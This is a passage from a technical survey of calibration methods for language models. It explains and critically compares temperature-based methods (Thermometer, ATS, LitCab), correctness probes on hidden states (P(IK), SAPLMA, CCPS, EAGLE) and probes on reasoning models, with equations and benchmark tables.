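Here p(yₙ | hₙ, τₖ) is the probability of the right answer after dividing the logits by τₖ, so the first term is the total NLL with its sign reversed. The second term is a prior that penalizes temperatures near zero and very large ones. It is a gamma distribution with shape 1.25 and scale 4, so g(τ) is proportional to τ^0.25 · e^(−τ/4). The prior only mildly favors a temperature of 1, which leaves the model unchanged, since its density is 93% of the peak at 2 and 19% at 10. With λ at 0.01, the prior matters even less. Raising λ to 1 worsened the ECE on MMLU from 0.078 to 0.101, and removing the prior made training unstable.

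Shen and colleagues motivate the average statistically by treating each prompt as a measurement of the task's unknown temperature, with a variance of 0.01. Combining N measurements gives their average, which has a variance of 0.01/N. For the 1,533 questions in MMLU's professional law subject, the average's standard deviation is 0.0026, which is small enough to ignore. The calculation assumes that all questions in a task share one temperature.

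For a new task, the trained network needs only a sample of prompts, without answers, and its outputs are averaged in the same way. The network for Llama-2-Chat 7B has about 6 million weights and slows the model by about 0.5%. It has to be nonlinear to work well, since a single linear layer gave an ECE of 0.102 on MMLU.

Free-form answers need an extra step, because a temperature acts on one token at a time. Shen and colleagues let the model write its answer, then add that answer to the prompt and ask whether it is correct, with "A" for yes and "B" for no. This turns the problem into a two-option multiple-choice question, much like the P(True) method of Kadavath and colleagues. Thermometer then calibrates the model's choice between "A" and "B". To label these choices, Shen and colleagues counted an answer as right if it shared any word with the reference answer. This test is lenient, since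 a wrong answer could pass by sharing a word such as "the".

They tested Thermometer on MMLU by training it on 56 subjects, applying it to the remaining one, and repeating this for all 57. They did the same with 23 tasks from BIG-bench, a more varied collection that includes unit conversion, film dialogue and digits drawn in text characters. For free-form answers they used MRQA, a set of reading-comprehension datasets, training on six and testing on six others. The table gives the average ECE. The shared temperature is a single value fitted on the tasks used to train Thermometer.

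| Model and benchmark | Uncorrected | Shared temperature | Thermometer | Temperature fitted with the target's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, MMLU | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, BIG-bench | 0.233 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.044 |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, MRQA | 0.127 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.029 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, MMLU | 0.181 | 0.093 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, BIG-bench | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.078 | 0.043 |

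On MMLU, most of the reduction in Llama's calibration error comes from the shared temperature, which removes 0.141 without using any data from the new subject. Thermometer removes another 0.041. That is still a useful gain, because it closes about 70% of the gap between the shared temperature and one fitted with the subject's own labels. The gain looks smaller on the NLL, which is 1.760 before correction, 1.253 with the shared temperature, 1.220 with Thermometer and 1.205 with the temperature fitted with the subject's labels.

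Thermometer's advantage is less consistent elsewhere. With Llama, it only tied with the shared temperature on BIG-bench. On MRQA, it did better on four of the six datasets, but its overall lead was within the margin of error. With FLAN-T5-XL, an older type of model with a separate encoder, it had a lower ECE than the shared temperature on 20 of the 23 BIG-bench tasks. The features of a prompt therefore seem to indicate the right temperature in some settings, but not reliably enough to always beat a shared temperature.

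Leaving out one MMLU subject is also a fairly easy test, because the other 56 have the same four-option format and many subjects closely resemble others, such as high-school and college biology. Shen and colleagues also trained Thermometer on BIG-bench and applied it to MMLU, and did the reverse. Thermometer reduced calibration error in both directions, usually by more than a shared temperature transferred in the same way. A Thermometer network trained on one language model could also set temperatures for larger models in the same family.

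Thermometer needs a good number of labelled tasks to learn from. Its ECE on MMLU fell sharply when the number of training subjects rose from five to ten, and more slowly from there to 56. When about thirty labelled questions were available from the new task, an ordinary temperature fitted to them performed equally well.

### Adaptive Temperature Scaling: one scale for each token

A single temperature fitted on ordinary text mostly reflects tokens whose confidence nobody needs to know. In "The capital of France is Paris", only the last word answers the question. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that such a temperature leaves post-trained models overconfident on the tokens that matter. Their method, ATS, predicts a separate scale at every token position.

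A calibration head reads the last hidden states and produces a number s for each position. ATS multiplies all the logits at that position by eˢ before the softmax:

q = softmax(eˢ · z)

The exponential keeps the multiplier positive. If s is −0.69, the multiplier is 0.5, which is the same as a temperature of 2. The output matrix has many more rows than columns, so the logits normally determine h, and the head could in principle take them as input instead. But Xie and colleagues found the logits less effective as features, and in Llama-2-7B the logit vector is also about eight times as long as the hidden state.

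The training loss matters as much as the head. ATS is trained on text with known next tokens, and ordinary cross-entropy would minimize the NLL of those tokens. This can reward more confidence in a wrong prediction. Suppose the model gives 0.30 to its top token, 0.25 to the token that actually follows, and 0.01 to each of 45 others. A temperature of 0.5 raises the correct token's probability to 0.40 and reduces the loss from 1.39 to 0.92, but it also raises the wrong top token's probability from 0.30 to 0.57.

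ATS avoids this by using a different target when the top token is wrong. For a vocabulary of V tokens and a correct token y, the loss is

−(1 − α) · ln q(y), if the model's top token is y

−(α/V) · Σᵢ ln q(i), otherwise

The second line is lowest when every token has the same probability, so a wrong prediction always pulls the head towards a flatter distribution. The weight α sets the balance between the two. Consider a group of tokens on which the model is right with frequency a. If the head could choose any distribution, it would minimize the expected loss by giving the top token a probability of nearly

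a(1 − α) / [a(1 − α) + (1 − a)α]

With α = 0.5 this equals a, so the loss is minimized when confidence equals accuracy. For tokens that are right 70% of the time, the loss is minimized at a confidence of 0.95 with α = 0.1 and 0.61 with α = 0.6. The head can only rescale the logits, so it cannot reach these values exactly.

Xie and colleagues trained ATS on a version of Alpaca with responses written by GPT-4, then tested it on MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. None of the training data came from these benchmarks. The table gives the ECE of ATS alongside that of a single temperature fitted on the same instructions.

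| Model and benchmark | Uncorrected | One temperature | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat, MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat, MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
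| Llama-2-13b-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |

ATS has the lower ECE in every row, often by a wide margin, although Qwen's ECE barely changes on TriviaQA. It is less clear that reading the hidden state explains the gains. On MMLU with Llama-2-7b-Chat, an ATS head trained with ordinary cross-entropy lowered ECE only to 0.226. Changing the loss lowered it to 0.125, so the loss accounts for more of the improvement over a single temperature than the head does. The single temperature in the table was fitted with the ordinary loss, which put it at a disadvantage. The main comparison does not include a single temperature fitted with the new loss, which would have shown how much the hidden state adds.

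The choice of the weight α also makes the test slightly less independent than it looks. Xie and colleagues report that an α of 0.6 gave a better ECE than 0.5 on MMLU (0.113) but began to do worse on TriviaQA, which suggests that results on the test benchmarks influenced the choice. An α of 0.1 would have given an ECE of 0.197 on MMLU.

The Brier scores are more mixed than the ECE. For Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU, ATS lowers the score from 0.313 to 0.227. A constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would score 0.249, so the corrected confidences contain useful information about which answers are right. On TruthfulQA, however, ATS scores 0.264, which is worse than the constant's 0.218. ATS beats the constant in five of the nine rows. For Llama-2-13b-Chat on TriviaQA, ATS and the single temperature have almost the same ECE, but ATS has a worse Brier score (0.200 versus 0.185), probably because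 it separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

Xie and colleagues obtained these results with a large head, a full transformer layer that also reads the hidden states of earlier tokens. In Llama-2-7B, such a layer has about 200 million weights. Much smaller heads did almost as well. On MMLU, the ECE was 0.140 with a linear layer and 0.132 with a small network.

### LitCab: a shift for every vocabulary item

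Both methods so far rescale the logits and keep their order. LitCab, the method of Liu and colleagues, adds a different amount to each logit, which it computes from h with one linear layer:

z′ = z + Ah + b

LitCab adds Ah + b to the original logits z = Wh, which gives (W + A)h + b. This has the same effect as retraining the model's output matrix without changing the layers below it. For Llama-2-7B, A has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or 131 million weights, just under 2% of the model.

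Unlike a temperature, the shift can change which token has the highest logit. In the toy model from the first section, h is (2, 1) and the logits of "Paris", "Rome" and "Berlin" are 3, 2 and 1. If the row of A for "Rome" is (1, 0) and all the other rows are zero, the logit of "Rome" rises from 2 to 4 and overtakes that of "Paris".

Liu and colleagues train the layer to separate right answers from wrong ones. For short answers, the reference answer y serves as the right one, and three incorrect answers y′ sampled from the model serve as the wrong ones. With the geometric mean of the adjusted token probabilities as the confidence c, the loss for a question is

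Σ max(0, 1 + c(y′) − c(y))

Losses of this form usually stop decreasing once the right answer is ahead by a set margin. Here the margin is 1, the largest possible difference between two confidences, so the loss always decreases as c(y) moves towards 1 and c(y′) towards 0. Confidences of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.8, and 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.2. The loss trains the layer to rank answers, but it doesn't make a confidence of 0.7 correspond to 70% accuracy. Any calibration has to come from the limits on what one linear layer can learn from a small training set.

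The training data also differ from those of the other methods. Liu and colleagues collected right and wrong answers for each task and trained a separate calibrator on each set, so their results do not show whether LitCab carries over to a new task. In five of the eight tasks they tested, the answers are a phrase or a sentence. In the other three, BioGen (biographies), WikiGen (encyclopedia-style descriptions) and QAMPARI (questions with several answers), they scored each claim separately. The table gives the ECE for Llama-2-7B.

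| Task | Uncorrected | One temperature | LitCab | LitCab and a temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.171 | 0.165 | 0.101 | 0.083 |
| SciQ | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| TriviaQA | 0.112 | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.138 | 0.161 | 0.105 | 0.103 |
| WikiQA | 0.075 | 0.066 | 0.075 | 0.074 |
| BioGen | 0.169 | 0.246 | 0.166 | 0.243 |
| WikiGen | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.037 | 0.065 |
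| QAMPARI | 0.290 | 0.303 | 0.096 | 0.104 |
| Average | 0.137 | 0.145 | 0.093 | 0.104 |

LitCab lowers the average ECE by about a third, but QAMPARI accounts for more than half of that reduction. Without QAMPARI, the average falls from 0.115 to 0.093. On TriviaQA and WikiQA, a single temperature does slightly better than LitCab. On the three longer tasks, the temperature was fitted on poor data. There were no reference texts, so Liu and colleagues used the model's own correct claims, which biased the temperature toward raising confidence. The five short tasks give a fairer comparison. Their average ECE is 0.118 uncorrected, 0.112 with a temperature, 0.089 with LitCab and 0.084 with both. The further gain from adding a temperature to LitCab would be expected if LitCab's loss does not itself put the confidences on the right scale.

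LitCab's ability to reorder answers had less effect than its design would suggest. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on the most confident half of the answers. Averaged over the eight tasks, it was 0.461 with LitCab and 0.459 with temperature scaling, which preserves the original order in these tests. On TriviaQA, accuracy was lower with LitCab (0.478) than with temperature scaling (0.500). But LitCab improved the very top of the TriviaQA ranking, where the largest set of most-confident answers with at least 60% accuracy grew from 11% to 20% of all answers.

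### What each method can change

The methods share an input, but their outputs give them very different powers.

| | Thermometer | ATS | LitCab |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it computes from h | One temperature for a dataset | One scale for each token position | A shift for each vocabulary item at each position |
| Top token at each step | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change |
| Ranking of different questions by confidence | Nearly unchanged within a dataset | Can change | Can change |
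| Training data | Labelled questions from other tasks | General instructions with model-written responses | Labelled questions from the same task |

Thermometer is the safest because it cannot change which option the model chooses, and a bad prediction can only make the model overconfident or underconfident across the whole dataset. But averaging its predictions over the dataset discards the advantage that motivated using h. If the history and law questions from the earlier example arrive as one dataset, Thermometer cannot treat them differently. Its success on MMLU therefore supports a narrower claim, that hidden states contain information about the kind of task the model is facing.

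ATS can assign different confidences to a history question and a law question even when their logits are equal, without changing the top answer to either. For longer answers, it preserves the text the model writes when it always picks the most probable token. LitCab can correct the answer as well as the confidence, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. This can be avoided if the original model writes the answer and LitCab only scores it.

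### How finely should a temperature vary?

Shen and colleagues found that Thermometer performed slightly but consistently better with a temperature averaged over the dataset than with a separate temperature for each question. ATS instead varies the temperature within a single answer.

Averaging helps when the network's prediction errors are larger than the real differences between questions. Suppose half the questions need a temperature of 1.5 and the other half need 2.5. The average, 2, is wrong by 0.5 for every question, so its squared error is 0.25. If individual predictions are right on average but have a standard deviation of 0.8, their mean squared error is 0.64, so the average is better. If the standard deviation is 0.3, their mean squared error is 0.09, and separate temperatures are better.

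The measured difference is small. When Shen and colleagues estimated the temperature from one prompt, the ECE on MMLU was 0.081, compared with 0.074 from 16 prompts and 0.078 from 128, each with a margin of error of about 0.008. Thermometer's training also does little to teach the network how questions within a subject differ, because the loss depends only on the network's average output over a batch of 128 prompts. Training on one prompt at a time would reward learning these differences. Shen and colleagues tried this and got an ECE of 0.083, but they still averaged the network's output over 128 prompts in testing, which would have hidden any differences it had learned.

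Xie and colleagues compared ATS with a single temperature trained with a different loss, not with an average of ATS's own predictions. Comparing the two papers' results doesn't settle the question either. Thermometer's 0.078 on MMLU is an average over subjects, while ATS's 0.125 pools all the questions, which favors ATS because errors in different subjects can cancel. But Thermometer had the advantage of training on 56 related subjects, while ATS was trained on general instructions.

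A more recent experiment favours the single temperature. In *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied a technique for generating text faster, in which a small model drafts tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them. The large model accepts more drafts when the small model's probabilities are closer to its own. A single temperature increased the number of tokens produced per check by up to about 10%. Their analysis of the best possible adjustment for each token showed that larger gains were possible, but the token-level methods they tried did not achieve them. This failure is significant because the large model supplies a full target distribution at every token, which is a much richer signal than whether a token was right or wrong. Still, a small draft model's hidden state may hold less information than that of the models ATS was built for.

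Work on image classifiers suggests another reason why varying the temperature may bring only modest gains. *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps* (2026) compares a method that predicts one temperature per image with one that applies a curve to the logits while preserving their order. Both methods use the same information, a few of the model's largest probabilities or logits, and the curve calibrates better. The paper concludes that a temperature is limited mainly because it scales all of an input's logits by the same factor, not because it is predicted from too little information about the input. If this holds for language models, a more flexible correction based on the output could bring some of the gains sought from the hidden state.

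Averaging also has the practical drawback of requiring a dataset. A chat assistant may get a legal question followed by a recipe request, and someone would have to decide which prompts belong together before Thermometer could average over them. ATS doesn't require prompts to be grouped.

### The methods as later baselines

Later papers have used and cited these methods, but several omit them from obvious comparisons. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of self-improving language models, adopts Thermometer as its calibration step. In their tests of DACA, Luo and colleagues excluded methods that need labels and extra training. Tan and colleagues compared BaseCal with a temperature fitted on labelled data, but not with any of the three methods. Jin and colleagues discuss Thermometer and LitCab, but the only post-hoc method they test is a single temperature. These papers therefore do not rank the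 three methods against one another or against newer calibrators.

Reading h also limits where the methods can be used, because it requires access to the model's activations. Companies that offer a model only through an online service generally do not provide these. A calibrator built for vectors of 4,096 numbers also does not work on vectors of another length. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) makes this objection to Thermometer, but grants that Thermometer transfers to some extent within model families and between related tasks. A temperature, by contrast, can be applied to any model that reports its probabilities, though its value may need to be refitted.

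## Predicting correctness directly from final-layer activations

Thermometer, ATS and LitCab all use the last hidden state to adjust probabilities that the model has already computed. A correctness probe instead estimates the probability that the answer is right directly from the hidden state. This is especially convenient for free-form answers, because it avoids having to combine token probabilities into a confidence for the whole answer.

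### Building a probe

To build a probe, one collects questions with known answers, has the model answer each one once or several times, and grades every answer as right (1) or wrong (0). A string match is enough to grade multiple-choice answers. For free text, a second language model usually judges whether the answer means the same as the reference, and its mistakes become errors in the labels. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi et al., 2025) uses GPT-4o-mini for this and cites an earlier comparison in which accuracy graded by GPT-4 differed from accuracy graded by people by an average of 4.5%.

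The next step is to store the last hidden state h at a chosen token, often the last token of the answer. A logistic regression then turns h into a confidence:

c = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w and the constant b minimize the NLL of the grades. If h has 4,096 dimensions, the logistic regression has 4,097 parameters to fit. A small neural network can replace the logistic regression.

Suppose two answers have the same option probabilities, but their hidden states differ along one direction, with values of 1 and −1. If the probe's weight for that direction is 1.5, its confidences are σ(1.5) = 0.82 and σ(−1.5) = 0.18.

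The last step is to rescale the probe's output on held-out data, for instance with Platt scaling. A probe has many weights and often few training examples, so it can be badly overconfident. With 4,096 dimensions and no more than 4,097 training answers, a logistic regression can usually fit every label, even if the labels are random. The NLL then keeps falling as the weights grow, and the training confidences approach 0 and 1. Penalizing large weights or stopping training early limits the problem, and rescaling can correct much of the remaining overconfidence.

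### P(IK), SAPLMA and ActCab

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained an early predictor of this kind, called P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". It estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly, given only the question. The estimate comes from a value head, an extra output beside the one that scores the next token. To train it, they sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label 1 and 10 times with the label 0, so the prediction that minimizes the NLL for that question is 2/3.

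The trivia-trained predictor in the first section, which ranked arithmetic questions well but was poorly calibrated on them, was a P(IK) model. P(IK) also rose, as it should, when the prompt included a relevant source document or a hint for solving a math problem.

SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) predicts whether a statement is true from a frozen model's activations, taken from the last layer or an earlier one. Its classifier is a network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, which has about 1.1 million weights when the activations have 4,096 dimensions.

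ActCab, a 2024 method from the group behind LitCab, sorts the training answers into bins by a preliminary confidence and replaces each answer's label of 0 or 1 with the accuracy of its bin. If 50 answers have preliminary confidences between 0.6 and 0.7 and 30 of them are right, all 50 get the soft label 0.6. This trains the probe towards the quantity that ECE measures. But right and wrong answers in the same bin get the same label, so the soft labels don't help the probe tell them apart.

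### CCPS: testing how firmly the model holds its answer

Khanmohammadi and colleagues' method, CCPS, moves the hidden state in the direction that makes the model's answer less likely, records how the output changes, and gives the classifier those changes rather than the hidden state itself. They hypothesize that right answers tend to come from hidden states whose output changes less when they are moved this way.

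For a token t in the answer, the direction is the gradient of −ln p(t) with respect to h. When the logits are Wh, this gradient is

g = Σᵥ p(v) · wᵥ − wₜ

where wᵥ is the row of W for token v. CCPS scales g to length 1, which gives a direction d, and computes new logits at h + εd for five step sizes: 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20.

In the toy model from the first section, h is (2, 1) and the probabilities of "Paris", "Rome" and "Berlin" are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The gradient for "Paris" is (−0.09, −0.24), so d is (−0.35, −0.94). A step of 0.5 lowers the probability of "Paris" to 0.57, and "Rome" overtakes "Paris" after a step of about 1.07.

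CCPS computes 75 features for each token, including the entropy of the original distribution, the step size needed to change the top token, the gap between the two highest logits after each step, and the divergence between the original and perturbed distributions. When the answer is a lettered option, a small network with 9,542 weights turns the features of that single token into a confidence. For longer answers, a network with about 22,000 weights processes the sequence of tokens. Training first separates the features of right and wrong answers, then minimizes the NLL of the grades. LitCab needs 525 million weights for the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

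Two answers with the same probability can require steps of different sizes to change the top token. If only two tokens were competing, the step would equal the gap between their logits divided by the distance between their rows in W. But the perturbed logits are z + εWd, and d depends only on W and the original probabilities, so nearly all the features can be computed from the full set of logits and the fixed output matrix. The exceptions involve the length of h and its similarity to the perturbed vector. CCPS is therefore evidence that the logits contain much more information than the top probability, not that the hidden state adds information to them.

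Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a free-form version of MMLU, and MMLU-Pro, a harder test that often has more than four options. They compared CCPS with baselines including LitCab, P(IK), SAPLMA and Calibration-Tuning, which fine-tunes the model to judge its own answers. They report that CCPS lowered ECE by about 55% and the Brier score by 21% relative to the strongest earlier method, and raised AUROC by 6 points. The table compares CCPS with the best baseline on each measure separately, so the three baseline figures in a row may come from different methods.

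| Benchmark and model | ECE: best rival | ECE: CCPS | Brier: best rival | Brier: CCPS | AUROC: best rival | AUROC: CCPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.065 | 0.181 | 0.171 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.121 | 0.063 | 0.170 | 0.131 | 0.653 | 0.816 |
| MMLU, Mistral-Small-24B | 0.082 | 0.058 | 0.151 | 0.115 | 0.782 | 0.833 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.272 | 0.063 | 0.159 | 0.108 | 0.672 | 0.828 |
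| MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.166 | 0.045 | 0.247 | 0.200 | 0.636 | 0.679 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.204 | 0.042 | 0.287 | 0.201 | 0.680 | 0.740 |
| MMLU-Pro, Mistral-Small-24B | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.274 | 0.186 | 0.601 | 0.772 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.236 | 0.046 | 0.300 | 0.185 | 0.703 | 0.778 |
| Free-form MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.088 | 0.080 | 0.211 | 0.202 | 0.709 | 0.693 |
| Free-form MMLU, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.094 | 0.067 | 0.226 | 0.225 | 0.693 | 0.666 |
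| Free-form MMLU, Mistral-Small-24B | 0.108 | 0.068 | 0.228 | 0.208 | 0.682 | 0.714 |
| Free-form MMLU, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.131 | 0.087 | 0.262 | 0.233 | 0.623 | 0.664 |

CCPS has the lowest ECE and Brier score in every row. Its lead is largest on MMLU-Pro and small on free-form answers, where Calibration-Tuning ranks answers better for two of the four models. For Llama on free-form MMLU, CCPS's Brier score of 0.202 is only slightly better than the 0.21 from always giving the model's accuracy as the confidence.

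The training data came from 16 public question-answering datasets, including CommonsenseQA and the science datasets ARC and SciQ, but not MMLU. The multiple-choice training questions had the same format as the test questions, with lettered options, five worked examples in the prompt and a one-token answer. Each model had its own classifier, with a separate one for free-form answers. The tests therefore differed from the training data in subject and difficulty but not in format.

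The models answered 68% to 84% of the multiple-choice training questions correctly, but only 34% to 57% of the MMLU-Pro questions. A calibrator that had mainly learned how often the model was right on the training questions would be far too confident on MMLU-Pro, and this seems to have happened to the competing methods. Their Brier scores on MMLU-Pro were all worse than the 0.23 to 0.25 obtained by always predicting the model's accuracy on that test. CCPS beat this baseline for all four models without using any labels from MMLU-Pro.

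These results are weak evidence of how CCPS compares with a well-trained probe, because P(IK) and SAPLMA, as Khanmohammadi and colleagues rebuilt them, had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.56 throughout, close to guessing. The probes may have been badly tuned, since all methods shared the same learning rate and number of training steps, or they may have failed to carry over to the new questions. The evidence for the perturbation itself is also limited, because it comes from an analysis of which features most influenced the classifier. Several of the top features came from the perturbed states, but the entropy of the original output also ranked highly. Training the same classifier on the unperturbed features alone would show how much the perturbation adds.

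CCPS also takes more compute than a plain probe because it needs a gradient for every token in the answer and five more passes through the output layer.

### EAGLE: a self-rating from several layers

Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, avoid training a classifier. Their method, EAGLE, puts the question and the model's answer into a new prompt and asks for a rating from 0, very likely incorrect, to 9, very likely correct. It takes the hidden states at the position where the model would write the digit, from each of the last k layers, and multiplies each by the output matrix. The logits from the k layers are then averaged, and a softmax over the ten digits gives a probability P(s) for each rating s. The score is the expected rating:

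Σₛ s · P(s)

Dividing the expected rating by 9 gives a confidence between 0 and 1. If the ratings 9, 7 and 2 have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected rating is 7.7 and the confidence is 0.86. Using only the most likely rating, 9, would give a confidence of 1.

The table gives averages over TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems). The baselines were P(True), two methods that compare several sampled answers, and a weighted version of the answer's probability.

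| Model | ECE: best rival | ECE: EAGLE | AUROC: best rival | AUROC: EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.126 | 0.032 | 0.605 | 0.616 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.090 | 0.031 | 0.602 | 0.641 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.198 | 0.140 | 0.688 | 0.705 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.124 | 0.062 | 0.578 | 0.648 |

EAGLE improves calibration much more than ranking. For Llama-3-8B on MMLU, its ECE is only 0.004, but its AUROC is 0.551, barely above the 0.5 that a constant score would get. Xiao and colleagues also tuned EAGLE's settings on data from each benchmark but did not calibrate the baselines. The ECE comparison would have been fairer if they had fitted a temperature or an isotonic regression to the baselines on the same data.

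For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, averaging the logits over several layers instead of using the last layer alone cut the ECE of the expected rating from 0.188 to 0.017. This may be because averaging shrinks the logits, as a temperature above 1 would. Suppose the last layer gives the ratings 9 and 5 logits of 4 and 0, and an earlier layer gives both a logit of 0. The averages are 2 and 0, the same as dividing the last layer's logits by 2. Xiao and colleagues report only ECE for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the other layers also help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

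The wording of the request also affects the results. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B's AUROC fell from 0.683 to 0.610 when the rating scale ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 9. On TriviaQA, asking for an explanation before the rating raised the model's ECE from 0.017 to 0.136.

### Probes on models that reason

A model that reasons at length before answering often reaches an answer and then tries another approach, so one response can contain several intermediate answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether each one is correct. They split the reasoning wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract and grade the answer in each piece. The probe takes the last-layer hidden state at the piece's final token. They allowed the probe up to one hidden layer, but many of the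 selected probes were linear.

The experiments used five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason through reinforcement learning. Each probe was trained and tested on the same kind of problem. The datasets were GSM8K, MATH (harder than GSM8K), AIME (an olympiad qualifying exam) and KnowLogic (logic puzzles). The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the range of ECE across all six models.

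| Dataset | AUROC, Llama 8B | ECE, Llama 8B | Brier score, Llama 8B | ECE, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.01–0.05 |
| MATH | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.03–0.13 |
| AIME | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.08–0.14 |
| KnowLogic | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.03–0.10 |

On mathematics, these simple probes rank answers well and have fairly low calibration errors. On the logic puzzles, the Llama probe is only slightly better than a constant guess. About 44% of the intermediate answers were right, so giving every answer the same 44% confidence would yield a Brier score of about 0.25, compared with the probe's 0.23. The AIME figures are less certain because the distilled models were tested on at most 30 problems.

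The low ECE does not follow automatically from the training loss. Most intermediate answers were right on the easier datasets, so Zhang and colleagues multiplied the loss on right answers by wα, where w is the ratio of wrong to right answers and α is an adjustable factor. For a group of answers that are right with frequency r, the loss is lowest at a confidence of

wαr / (wαr + 1 − r)

If 75% of all answers are right, w is 1/3. With α = 1, a group of answers that is right 75% of the time then gets a confidence of only 0.5, and removing this distortion requires α = 3. The search over α and other settings ranked the probes by accuracy, not calibration. The last step of the recipe, rescaling on held-out answers, would correct any remaining distortion of this kind.

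The probe can also save computation. Zhang and colleagues stopped the Llama model's reasoning on MATH once the probe's confidence in an intermediate answer exceeded 0.9. Accuracy stayed at 88.6%, and the model generated 19% fewer tokens. A threshold of 0.85 cut tokens by 24% but lowered accuracy to 88.2%.

They suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal, because a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which does not reason in this way, did much worse on MATH. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, since the instruction-tuned model supplied one answer for each of at most 1,000 problems, whereas the reasoning model supplied 6,259 intermediate answers.

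### When to take the activation

A probe at the end of the question can help decide whether to answer, or which model should answer, before generation starts. A probe at the end of the answer runs too late for that but can use the answer itself.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on a reasoning model's hidden states at the ends of paragraphs, to predict whether the next intermediate answer would be right. The probe's accuracy improved mostly in the first tenth of the reasoning and in the last tenth, just before the answer appeared. ECE reached its minimum of 0.03 about 60% of the way through, but the Brier score kept improving until the end. The later hidden states therefore mainly helped the probe separate right answers from wrong ones.

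In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) interrupt a model during a mathematical problem and have it write a question about its own unfinished solution. Before the model sees any reply, a probe uses the last hidden states from before and after the question to predict how often the model will reach the right answer if it continues. The probe's Brier score improved with model size, from 0.157 for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.121 for one with 14 billion. Using both hidden states gave better predictions than using either alone. But when the model received a reply and revised its work, the revision was about as likely to make a correct solution wrong as to fix a wrong one.

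### One answer or the success rate

A probe at the end of the question cannot know which answer the model will sample, so its natural target is the model's success rate on the question. A probe at the end of the answer usually predicts whether that one answer is right. Yang and colleagues prove how the Brier scores for the two targets are related. If μ is the success rate on a question, then on average

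Brier score against single answers = Brier score against success rates + mean of μ(1 − μ)

If a model solves a question three times in ten, a confidence of 0.3 has zero error against the success rate but an expected Brier score of 0.21 against single answers. The same probe can therefore score much better against success rates than against single answers, so the scores of 0.121 to 0.157 for predicted success rates are not directly comparable with those for individual intermediate answers.

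The better target depends on the decision. Deciding whether to accept a particular answer requires the probability that it is right, while deciding how many attempts to make requires the success rate μ, since the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts is 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ. With μ = 0.3, four attempts succeed at least once 76% of the time, but a prediction based on whether one sampled answer was right would be 0 or 1, even if that were known perfectly. On MATH problems with Qwen3-8B, Yang and colleagues found that for 16 attempts, predictions based on the correctness of a single answer had a mean squared error of 0.125, compared with 0.027 for a probe trained on success rates.

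One study trained linear probes on activations from the last token of the question, averaged over all layers rather than taken from the last layer alone. It tested three models on seven datasets, with training and test questions of the same kind, and compared the probes with P(True) and with confidence the model stated in words, each with and without rescaling by isotonic regression. The probes had the lowest Brier score on all seven datasets for Olmo-3-7B and on five for Qwen3-8B. They failed for Qwen3-8B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where their predictions had a rank correlation of −0.01 with the true success rates. GPQA had only 348 training questions, compared with 7,473 for TriviaQA.

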